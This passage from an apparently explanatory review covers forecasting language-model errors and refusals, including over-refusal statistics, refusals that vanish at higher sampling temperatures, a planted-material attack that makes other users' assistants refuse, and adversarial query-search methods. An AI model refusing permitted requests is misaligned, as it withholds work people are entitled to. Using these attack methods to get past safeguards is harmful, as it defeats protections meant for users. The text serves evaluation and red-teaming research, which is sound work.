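They also looked at the largest errors of the best assessor for GPT-4o. The questions it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would get right were short and often looked straightforward. Those it wrongly predicted GPT-4o would get wrong were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. For example, it gave GPT-4o a 35% chance on a question about a drug store owner in Detroit who took his weekly cash to a bank in Canada, but GPT-4o answered correctly. The assessor had apparently learned that GPT-4o is more likely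 to get long technical questions wrong, which is reasonable on average but doesn't help with a short question that GPT-4o happens to get wrong.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead represent each question by its scores on 18 rubrics they wrote. Each rubric rates how much of one thing the question demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more.

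| Type of demand | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | attention; understanding language; producing language; forming concepts; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday life |
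| Other sources of difficulty (2) | how unusual the question is; how long a competent person would need for it |

For example, a puzzle in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has moved without her knowing may score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues explain each level by how many people one would have to ask to find someone who can meet the demand. For level 3, a sample of about 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including such a person, and each further level multiplies the sample by ten.

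People would take too long to rate thousands of questions, so the researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement) over the 18 scales.

The researchers use the ratings to measure a model's ability on each scale. They plot its success rate at every level, using only questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and got 62% of the questions used for that curve right. Copying the hardest of these questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Ability therefore depends much less on the choice of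 questions than accuracy does.

A model's profile of 18 abilities is alone enough to roughly predict its errors. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question requires 4, it will probably fail, even if it has extensive knowledge of the subject. Across the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step were much better at logical and quantitative problems and at identifying relevant information.

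For more exact forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each model. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. The team compared the assessors with a random forest that used word embeddings and with an 8-billion-parameter language model that they had trained to predict success from the text.

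They tested all three on new questions from tasks in the training data, on tasks left out of it, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and the observed success rate, so 0.01 is one percentage point. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| Test questions | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
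|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the trained language model did, but gave more accurate probabilities. Once the ratings existed, training took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. The ratings' main advantage was on new benchmarks, where the other two methods lost much more of their accuracy.

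GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. It was also the easiest to predict on familiar tasks with the other two methods, which didn't use GPT-4o's ratings of the questions. Its predictability therefore can't be due entirely to those ratings reflecting what GPT-4o itself finds difficult. Forecasts for reasoning models worsened more on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of variety in their questions, too few of which were hard enough to make such models fail.

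To get a forecast for a new question, a user must first have the question rated on every scale. If a large model does the rating, this may cost more than asking the question. The researchers got similar accuracy with only six of the scales, which would reduce the cost. The method still makes most sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences, or when one set of ratings can be used for many models.

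### Why the two studies differ

Better features explain only part of the gap between an AUROC of 0.84 and the 0.7 that the best assessors reached in PredictaBoard. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, word embeddings, a crude way to represent a question, reached 0.81 on familiar tasks. PredictaBoard's assessors used similar or better embeddings but mostly did little better than guessing.

The mix of questions probably explains more. Zhou and colleagues combined 20 benchmarks, some undemanding throughout, such as one on date arithmetic, and others very hard, such as one on olympiad mathematics. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right on an easy benchmark and 40% on a hard one, with 500 questions in each. An assessor that can tell only which benchmark a question comes from will have an AUROC of 0.77 over all 1,000 questions, but 0.5 within either benchmark. PredictaBoard's main test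 used only MMLU-Pro, so its assessors could gain less this way, although that benchmark covers many subjects.

The more relevant figure depends on how varied the inputs are. A company that receives everything from spelling corrections to mathematical proofs can use an assessor that separates easy kinds of work from hard ones. A law firm that sends only contract questions needs one that separates easy contract questions from hard ones, so the PredictaBoard result is the better warning for it. The multicalibration methods described earlier can correct an assessor's wrong probabilities for contract questions, but they cannot identify which of those questions are hard.

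The models also differed. Many of those in PredictaBoard were small and inaccurate, which made them hard to predict, while the averages in the table above favour accurate models. An assessor trained on MMLU-Pro alone and tested on BIG-Bench Hard also had less varied training data than one trained on 19 of 20 benchmarks.

Better features do seem to matter on unfamiliar questions. All three methods in the study by Zhou and colleagues were trained on the same questions, but the demand ratings predicted performance on new benchmarks much better than the other two. The word embeddings fell to an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o, so they ranked failures above successes more often than not. This can happen when researchers leave out one benchmark at a time. If they leave out a hard benchmark, the training questions are easier on average, so an assessor that has learned little more than the average success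 rate will overestimate success on the hard benchmark. It will likewise underestimate success on an easy one.

A fairer comparison would use both kinds of features on the same questions and models. Zhou and colleagues mention that researchers could make such comparisons on PredictaBoard, possibly with their own assessor.

### Reading the prompt through the model

The people who run a model can also look inside it. A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, so it can use information about how this particular model processes the prompt that a rating of the text doesn't contain.

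In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026), Garg and Beck used a probe to predict which damaged prompts a model would fail on. They tested five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions about science, common sense and short passages. They damaged the prompts by deleting words, replacing them with words like "the" and "of", scrambling letters, or inserting irrelevant sentences. With half the text deleted, a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands became "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The answer options stayed intact, so a model could still choose "dry palms".

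The probe used the first layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Its average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model. Later layers improved this only slightly and inconsistently, so an operator could run the probe with very little compute.

Garg and Beck also measured the effect of flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts. These contained between 16.4% and 33.4% of all failures, compared with 10% in a random selection. Between 58% and 77% of the flagged prompts failed. The share of failures caught looks low partly because failures were common. If 40% of prompts fail, even a perfect probe limited to flagging 10% of prompts can catch only a quarter of the failures.

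These figures combine prompts with light and heavy damage. Heavily damaged prompts are more likely to fail, so the probe could do well just by detecting how damaged a prompt was. Garg and Beck knew of this problem and also tested probes at fixed levels of damage, but their figures for the riskiest 10% pool all levels. Another probe could distinguish damaged prompts from intact ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 after the first layer. If differently damaged versions of the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the error-predicting probe may also have benefited from recognising the question.

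An operator whose users send scanned documents full of errors could still use such a probe to decide when to ask for a cleaner copy. The evidence is weaker for ordinary, well-written questions, because they lack the damage that a probe can rely on. Garg and Beck limit the practical use to prompts that at least partly match those used for training.

The two small models trained from scratch on number sequences were easier to predict. When a model handled a damaged sequence well, its hidden state stayed close to its hidden state for the undamaged sequence. This similarity alone predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95 at fixed levels of damage. But someone who has the undamaged sequence has no reason to send the damaged one, so the measure is more useful for studying failures than for avoiding them.

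### The model's own confidence

One way to forecast errors with fewer resources is to ask the model whether it will get the question right. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate this before answering. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the estimates as satisfactory but weaker on new kinds of task, where assessors also have trouble.

Most measures of confidence are calculated after the model answers, including the starting scores in the multicalibration studies. Another method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers have the same meaning. This requires several runs, and a mistake the model makes every time will look like certainty.

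The methods often disagree. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yudi Pawitan and Chris Holmes, who found that measures of confidence correlated poorly with one another and only partly indicated whether an answer was right. They also cite evidence that training models on human ratings to make them more helpful damages these measures. According to the same review, Wout Schellaert and colleagues found that, across more than 100 tasks, separate assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did. An assessor learns from marked results, but a model may never have had feedback on how often it is right.

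Predicting which tasks are hard for an agent is different from predicting which attempt will fail. If an agent completes a booking task in half of its attempts, the best possible forecast before each attempt is a 50% chance of success. Someone reading the record of an attempt may see that the agent entered the wrong date and predict that it will fail. A confidence score that the agent gives at the end could therefore be more accurate than any assessor's forecast from before the attempt, but only if the agent recognises its own mistakes, and by then it may already have bought the ticket. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that people could not reliably anticipate the failures of a software engineering agent.

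### How well people predict errors

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, set up an online challenge in which people forecast whether GPT-4 would answer particular questions correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that the participants did only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so this result may not hold for people who have since had years of practice with language models.

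Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that people who had seen a model do well on some questions overestimated how well it would do on others. The effect was stronger for larger models when mistakes had serious consequences. We can safely assume that a person who solves a difficult equation can also add two numbers, but the same assumption about a model may be wrong. Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models' success on difficult questions did not guarantee success on easy ones in the same field, and that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable.

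Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people could not reliably judge from a model's explanation whether its answer was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, whether or not it was right.

The demand ratings also describe difficulty in terms that people understand, but they predict well over a wide range of questions, where models do fail more often on demanding questions on average. Carlini's participants had to judge individual questions, without the thousands of marked results that an assessor learns from. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people might predict better if they could see a model's ability profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing people and assessors on the same questions, which would show how much of the difference comes from the training data.

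### Rejecting inputs and picking them

A user can reject the inputs the model is predicted to be least likely to answer correctly, send them to a person, or pass them to a stronger model, which then doesn't have to run on most inputs. In 2022 Lexin Zhou and colleagues used a small language model to predict the failures of a larger one and caught nearly half of them before the larger model ran.

An evaluator or an adversary can use the same forecasts to choose the inputs that the user would reject. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model fails on 25% of all questions but on 45% of the bottom group. Finding a failure takes about four tries with random questions and about two with questions from the bottom group. When failures are this common, an assessor saves an adversary very few tries.

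Prediction could save many more tries when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 inputs and the riskiest tenth contains a third of the failures, which is about the best result in Garg and Beck, finding a failure there takes about 3,000 tries instead of 10,000. But the assessor has to learn from examples of failures, and at that failure rate a training set the size of PredictaBoard's would contain only about one. Anyone who wants to predict rare failures therefore has to find a good number of them some other way first.

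An operator who rejects risky inputs also makes an adversary's search harder. If the operator in the example accepts only the top group of 400 questions, the model still fails on 40 of them, and an adversary needs about ten tries to find a failure instead of four. The assessor wrongly predicted, with high confidence, that the model would answer those 40 questions correctly. An adversary who finds one can send it repeatedly, and the assessor will accept it every time. The operator could add known failures to the training data, but this helps only with similar inputs.

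Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use assessors to find weaknesses, but they expect the overall effect to be positive because safety researchers could find and fix the same weaknesses before release. This depends on researchers searching first and on the weaknesses being fixable. The assessors in PredictaBoard predict wrong answers to exam questions, but harmful answers and unwarranted refusals may follow other patterns. Predicting refusals, for instance, requires labelled examples of refusals.

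All of these tests ranked existing inputs. An adversary would gain more from an assessor that could help write new inputs on which the model fails. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a related property invertibility and think it would be valuable for red-teaming, but leave it to future work. Zhou and colleagues also say they have not explored using their rubrics to design new questions. One could ask a language model for a question that demands level 5 in logical reasoning and little else, then check whether the model under test fails on it.

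It is harder to generate inputs with an assessor than to rank them, because the search favours inputs that the assessor misjudges. Suppose a program rewrites a question thousands of times and keeps the version with the lowest predicted chance of a correct answer. That version will probably look unlike anything in the training data, and the assessors in both studies became less accurate even on ordinary questions from a new benchmark. The program may have found a question that the model can't answer, or one that the model answers easily and the assessor misjudges. Someone has to send the question to the model to find out which.

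## Predicting refusals

An assessor can learn to predict refusals the same way it learns to predict wrong answers, but someone first has to decide which refusals are failures. Refusing to explain how lock picking works may be right in an app for children but wrong in a course for locksmiths. A model can fail either by refusing a request that its policy allows (a false refusal) or by answering one that its policy forbids (a missed refusal).

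### Two kinds of failure in one rate

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, and its developer's policy allows 800 of them and forbids 200:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 100 | 700 |
| Forbidden | 100 | 100 |

The model refuses 20% of all requests, the same share that a model following the policy perfectly would refuse. But it refuses one in eight allowed requests and answers half of the forbidden ones. These errors cancel out in the overall rate, so an evaluator has to report refusal rates for allowed and forbidden requests separately.

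Reducing missed refusals often increases false refusals, and vice versa. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested SafeDecoding, a method in which a more cautious model steers the first two tokens (words or parts of words) of each response. On Llama 3.1 8B, with very random sampling, it raised the share of harmful requests refused in one test set from 72% to 93%, but lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 93% to 71%. *RefusalBench* (2025) reports a similar trade-off when models should refuse because they lack the necessary information. On one dataset, false and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78.

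### From responses to a refusal probability

Researchers can estimate a prompt's refusal probability, r(x), by running the prompt several times and taking the share of responses labeled as refusals. They can then train an assessor to predict r(x) from the prompt. For an allowed request, the failure probability p(x) is r(x). For a forbidden request, it is 1 − r(x) if every non-refusal counts as a failure.

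A few runs can easily miss the occasional answer to a prompt that the model usually refuses. If the model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9, it will refuse five times in a row 59% of the time, and 20 times in a row 12% of the time.

Labelling responses as refusals or compliance is difficult. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, planned to sort ChatGPT's responses into these two groups but ended up with eight categories. Sometimes ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question, disputed the question's premise, or disclaimed the answer it then gave. The researchers counted all of these as refusals, and only 346 of the 646 refusals were plain rejections.

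The simplest way to label refusals is to search for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but this can miss refusals worded differently. Howard and colleagues took harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused at temperature 0 and ran them again at higher temperatures, which make less probable tokens more likely. Between temperatures 1 and 2, the share of responses with a familiar refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. The share that a majority of three judge models labeled as refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%, so the model was mostly still refusing, but in different words. Keyword searches can also count responses that aren't refusals, such as a "No," that answers a yes-or-no question.

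Judge models read the whole response, but they make mistakes too. On 50 responses, the panel of three agreed with the majority of three human annotators 45 times. Pairs of annotators agreed on 82% to 90% of the responses, so the panel agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In all five disagreements, the panel labeled the response a refusal and most of the annotators did not. One of these responses had declined a request for Sherlock Holmes's medical records.

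### How often the same prompt changes outcome

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that start the sequence of random choices) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance.

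Between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label, depending on the model, with an average of 24.9%. Partial answers explain part of this. If they count as refusals, 11.4% of prompts still changed outcome, and if they count as compliance, 17.8% did.

Between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label across the five seeds at temperature 0, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. The judge caused some of these changes. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times at temperature 0, but the judge labelled the identical responses differently for nine of those prompts.

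The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of 112 requests related to copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Whether a model should reproduce a copyrighted passage is less settled than whether it should encourage self-harm, so some of the instability may reflect an unclear policy.

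For Llama, a single run gave the same label as the majority of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. When the temperature was fixed, a single run matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that single-run tests can significantly misrepresent a model's safety and recommends running each prompt at least three times when temperatures vary.

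This conclusion is stronger for individual prompts than for averages. If partial answers count as compliance, an average prompt got its less common outcome in only 3.2% of runs. The variance of one run, r(1 − r), is never larger than the smaller of r and 1 − r, so its average over the prompts is at most about 0.032. The refusal rate from a single run of all 876 prompts therefore has a standard deviation of at most

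√(0.032 / 876) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. A single-run test can estimate how often a model refuses these prompts quite precisely while giving an unreliable list of the prompts it will answer. A person looking for a prompt to exploit needs the list.

Howard and colleagues tested a wider range of temperatures on seven open models. They used 2,650 prompts, including 1,300 that the models should refuse and 1,350 that they should answer. They recorded which prompts each model refused at temperature 0, then sampled ten responses to each prompt at three higher temperatures. The table gives the share of the original refusals that remained refusals for five of the models on WildJailbreak, the largest of the three prompt sets.

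| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 97.3% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.5% | 92.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2% | 92.2% | 90.7% |

The largest of the seven models, Qwen3.8-27B, lost the most refusals, so size did not prevent the loss. Some of the lost refusals were replaced by gibberish, which Howard and colleagues did not count as a refusal. At temperature 1, for between 3% and 17% of the prompts a model had originally refused, at least one of ten responses was coherent and not a refusal. At temperature 2, this rose to between 15% and 38%.

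Raising the temperature affected the two models differently. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3.8-27B refused 88% of harmful prompts at temperature 0 and 79% at temperature 2, but it also answered fewer harmless prompts, down from 92% to 85%. Gemma-4-E4B became more permissive, refusing fewer harmful prompts and answering slightly more of the harmless ones.

### False refusals triggered by wording

A request to kill a frozen computer program contains a violent word but asks for nothing violent. A model that refuses it has probably reacted to the word. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest to measure such mistakes. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts that contrast with them. A model that refuses every prompt, or every prompt with an alarming word, will do well on the unsafe prompts and badly on the safe ones.

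Justin Cui and colleagues used language models to write OR-Bench, a much larger set of 80,000 prompts meant to seem toxic but be harmless. It covers more kinds of wording, but nobody can check 80,000 prompts as carefully as 250, and if a prompt is actually harmful, a correct refusal will be counted as a false one.

At temperature 0, the seven models that Howard and colleagues tested answered between 78% and 95% of the safe prompts in XSTest. They answered fewer of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, between 69% and 89%. Like XSTest, JailbreakBench pairs harmful and harmless requests. False refusals are therefore still common in open models from 2026 when prompts are written to provoke them. Ordinary users send fewer such prompts, so they presumably get false refusals less often.

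### Personas, tasks and models

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, simultaneously measured how several factors affect false refusals. They gave 16 open models three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Most prompts asked how a particular kind of person, or persona, would respond, for example whether "a Muslim person" would call a text offensive. Testing every combination of the 15 personas and nine prompt phrasings would have taken too long, so the researchers drew ten at random for each text. They ran the models at temperature 0 and detected refusals by their opening words.

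| Factor | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model (offensiveness task) | 0% (Qwen2.5-32B) | 87.4% (Llama2-13B) |
| Task (average over models) | 1.4% (sentence logic) | 14.7% (offensiveness) |
| Persona (average over models and tasks) | 4.2% (able-bodied person) | 14.7% (Black person) |

The White person persona had the second-highest refusal rate, 12.3%, followed by the transgender woman, Muslim and transgender man personas at a little over 8%. In a regression that held the other factors fixed, the odds of a refusal were about 13 times as high for the Black person persona as for the man persona. The odds were 64 times as high for the offensiveness task as for sentence logic.

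Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues rank the model as the most important factor in refusals, followed by the task, persona and wording, and suggest that earlier studies overestimated the effect of personas. Their ranking averages over models that almost never refused, so it understates how much wording affected some of the others. On the offensiveness task, Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of prompts that let it answer freely instead of requiring a label. These prompts were a third of the total but account for nearly all of its refusals, since its overall rate was 13.2%. Without a persona, it refused almost nothing. Its refusals therefore depended on combining a persona with open-ended wording, and anyone could usually avoid them by changing either.

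The prompts asked about a group instead of coming from its members, so the result does not show that these models refuse Black or Muslim users more often. But a company that personalises a chatbot by adding each user's background to the prompt could create the same differences in refusals between its users. A model might reasonably decline to guess what a Black person would find offensive, since no single answer represents everyone in the group, and whether such a refusal counts as false depends on the policy.

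Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones. Llama's refusal rate on the offensiveness task fell from 87.4% for Llama2-13B to 0.1% for Llama3.2-3B. But the second generation of Gemma refused more often than the first, so false refusals do not always decline in newer models. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Forecasting refusals

Reuter and Schulze made an early attempt to predict refusals from the prompt alone. They labelled 1,706 of ChatGPT's responses by hand and trained a classifier that recognised refusals with 96% accuracy. They used it to label responses to 10,000 questions from Quora, then trained a second classifier to predict those labels from the questions. The second classifier was right on 76% of 985 new, hand-labelled questions.

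This was only a modest success, because always predicting compliance would have been right about 69% of the time. ChatGPT had complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, which made up about 60% of the sample. The words that best predicted refusal included "Trump", "stupid" and plural group names such as "girls" and "Muslims". Reuter and Schulze proposed sending each prompt several times in future, so that a classifier could predict its probability of refusal. Larsen took a step toward this by using features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms to predict which prompts would be unstable, with an AUROC of 0.73.

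On more recent models, a classifier that judges whether a prompt is harmful is still a rough predictor of refusals. Howard and colleagues compared the labels from Llama Guard 4, one such classifier, with whether their seven models refused at temperature 0. The two differed on 12% to 22% of prompts, depending on the model and the test set. Llama Guard 4 was built to detect harm, so its labels don't account for what each model tends to refuse.

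Probes can predict refusals much better than they predict wrong answers. Howard and colleagues trained a probe for each model on 1,000 prompts, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response began. On 500 other prompts, the probes predicted refusals at temperature 0 with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996. The probes that Garg and Beck trained to predict wrong answers had average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.80.

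Those tests used different prompts, but *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast within one study. It examined whether models that lack the knowledge to answer refuse or make something up. Predictions of which would happen were 7.4 percentage points better when based on the model's hidden state than when based on the words of the prompt. The hidden state's advantage was about 3 points or less for predicting whether an answer would be right. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden state must contain that information, but it need not contain information about whether the answer is correct.

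Howard tested the probes under easier conditions than an operator would face. Half of the 500 prompts were plainly harmful and half were harmless, so a probe that only distinguished the two would predict most refusals. The responses were also generated at temperature 0, which removes almost all of the randomness that limits forecasts of ordinary use. *EmoRSS* (2026) uses a similar probe to study emotional wording, a less obvious trigger. It measures how far a request moves the hidden state in the direction associated with refusal.

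### Models' forecasts of their own refusals

A user who can't see inside a model can ask it whether it would refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested this with 300 requests ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three phrasings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation.

| Model | Correct forecasts | Correct among the most confident forecasts |
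|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 76.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed its highest confidence in 85% of its forecasts, so a user could rely on those and treat the rest as uncertain. Llama's confidence was useless for this purpose because its most confident forecasts were less accurate than its forecasts overall. Llama also predicted refusal far too often.

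For most requests, it was easy to predict whether a model would refuse. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests and 57% of those rated likely harmful. If they also answered all the safer requests and refused all the clearly harmful ones, a forecaster who knew only the harm rating would be right about 93% of the time. Forecasts were much less accurate for requests that a model refused in some phrasings but not others, with accuracy ranging from 56% to 79%. Giving the same forecast for all three phrasings of such a request would be right up to two thirds of the time, so the two Claude models, at 75% to 79%, did only somewhat better.

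Gondil also infers that models are rarely ambivalent, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three phrasings run once each, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Finding ambivalent requests would take many runs of each phrasing.

A model may forecast its own refusals well only because it knows what AI models usually refuse, not because it knows itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested for this difference on nine other kinds of behaviour, including giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. Models that saw the test questions predicted their own behaviour with a correlation of 0.24. The same models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted the models' behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. Gondil didn't include such a comparison. A user who only wants a forecast could perhaps get one as good from a different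 model.

### Who benefits from predictable refusals

Users notice a false refusal immediately, unlike many wrong answers. They can restate the request more plainly or send it again, and knowing which words trigger refusals saves time. Rewording is harder for people who write in a second language, and an automated system may record a refusal without anyone reading it. The model's sensitivity to wording also weakens the refusals that the policy requires.

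People whose work or identity involves sensitive subjects may get false refusals far more often than average. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a historian who asks about massacres uses words that also appear in harmful requests. A low overall rate of false refusals can hide this, so developers should also apply the group checks described earlier to false refusals.

Developers can use predictable false refusals to find where the boundary between refusing and answering needs repair, and reducing false refusals doesn't always lead to more missed refusals. At temperature 0, Gemma-4-12B and the smaller Gemma-4-E2B refused almost the same share of XSTest's unsafe prompts (83.0% and 83.5%), but the larger model answered 95.2% of the safe prompts and the smaller answered 78.4%. Developers need new prompts to test a repair, because the model may have learned only that particular words are harmless.

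Making refusals more stable does not necessarily make them correct. Howard and colleagues' method checks how the model would begin its response at temperature 0. If it begins with a refusal, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the model samples a response at the chosen temperature. At temperature 2, this method raised the share of original refusals that remained from 91.9% to 98.3%. It also made false refusals permanent, and the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt set.

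Predictable refusals can also be used to harm other users. If a model refuses to process any document that contains certain material, someone could add that material to a shared file or a public web page so that other people's assistants refuse to summarise it. An evaluator who considers only the material might judge each refusal correct, even though the reader's request was allowed. This attack would be less effective if the model skipped only the offending passage and told the reader what it left out.

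## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

An assessor ranks inputs that someone already has. A search program writes new ones, sends them to the model and learns from the results. It repeats four steps:

1. Propose an input.
2. Send it to the model and observe the output.
3. Score the output by how close it came to a failure.
4. Use the score to propose a better input, and return to step 2.

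The search ends when the model fails or the search reaches a set limit. A search that scores near misses can need far fewer tries than one that picks inputs at random. For example, a lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, and a thief who gets no feedback until it opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 30 tries. The number of tries needed to find a model's failures likewise depends on how much its outputs reveal.

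### What the searcher can see

Most measurements of how much effort a search takes come from image classifiers. The searcher starts with a picture the model labels correctly and looks for a slightly altered copy that it mislabels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and the searcher may change any of them.

**Gradients.** Someone with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each number on the model's error. One calculation covers all 150,528 numbers. The fast gradient sign method then moves every number by a small amount α in the direction that increases the error:

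new picture = old picture + α × sign(gradient).

A stronger method, projected gradient descent, repeats this step many times and pulls the picture back whenever it strays too far from the original.

**Scores.** Some services return the model's confidence in each label. Let J(x) be its confidence in the right label minus its confidence in the strongest wrong one, so that the model mislabels the picture once J falls below zero. The searcher adds a small random change μu to the picture and calculates

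[J(x + μu) − J(x)] / μ × u.

The average of this over many random changes approximates the gradient of J, and the searcher changes the input in the opposite direction. Other programs make random changes and keep those that lower J. If J falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the label is still right, but the searcher has made progress.

If the service returns only a label, a small change to a correctly labelled picture usually leaves the label the same, so the searcher learns almost nothing. Searchers therefore tend to start from a heavily altered version that the model already mislabels. They move it towards the original in small steps and reject any step that restores the correct label.

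According to Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, the best attacks need dozens of queries when the model returns scores, but thousands when it returns only labels. *SurFree* (2020) reports that the first attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took hundreds of thousands of queries per picture with scores and about a million with labels. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 59 attack methods and found that pictures far from the model's decision boundary, where its label changes, took more queries.

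An attacker who sees only a model's outputs but can send unlimited queries would eventually know the label of every input, and would then have no disadvantage compared with an attacker who has the model itself. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) therefore treats these two kinds of access as ends of a scale.

A provider can make this search harder by falsifying the confidence scores it returns. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the model's raw scores by a random number before turning them into confidences. The top label stays the same, but a searcher can no longer tell whether a change in confidence came from the altered picture or from the random number. The defence made attacks that use scores much less successful. It has no effect on attacks that use only labels, and every input that made the model fail before still does.

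Dashtbani and colleagues also defeated an earlier defence that distorts scores in a fixed wave pattern. Their program reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised the success rate of attacks by more than 35%. An evaluator's search may therefore find nothing because a defence misleads that particular search program.

Searches for text that makes a model fail usually use a language model to propose changes to the text. Both attackers and safety researchers search this way for requests that get past language models' safeguards.

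### Failures close to inputs that work

Random testing can mislead an evaluator about how small a change to an input can make a model fail. Suppose an evaluator adds random noise to a picture many times, and the classifier mislabels only 1% of the noisy copies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that a change much smaller than the noise, in the right direction, can make the classifier fail.

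Their calculation assumes that the decision boundary near the picture is flat. The noise adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation s to each of the picture's numbers. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation s, however many numbers the picture has. If the boundary is at distance d, then

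error rate under noise = P(Z > d/s),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Z exceeds 2.33 with a probability of 1%, so an error rate of 1% means that the nearest error is 2.33s away.

The noise as a whole is much longer. Its typical length is s times the square root of the number of dimensions:

√(3 × 224 × 224) × s = √150,528 × s ≈ 388s.

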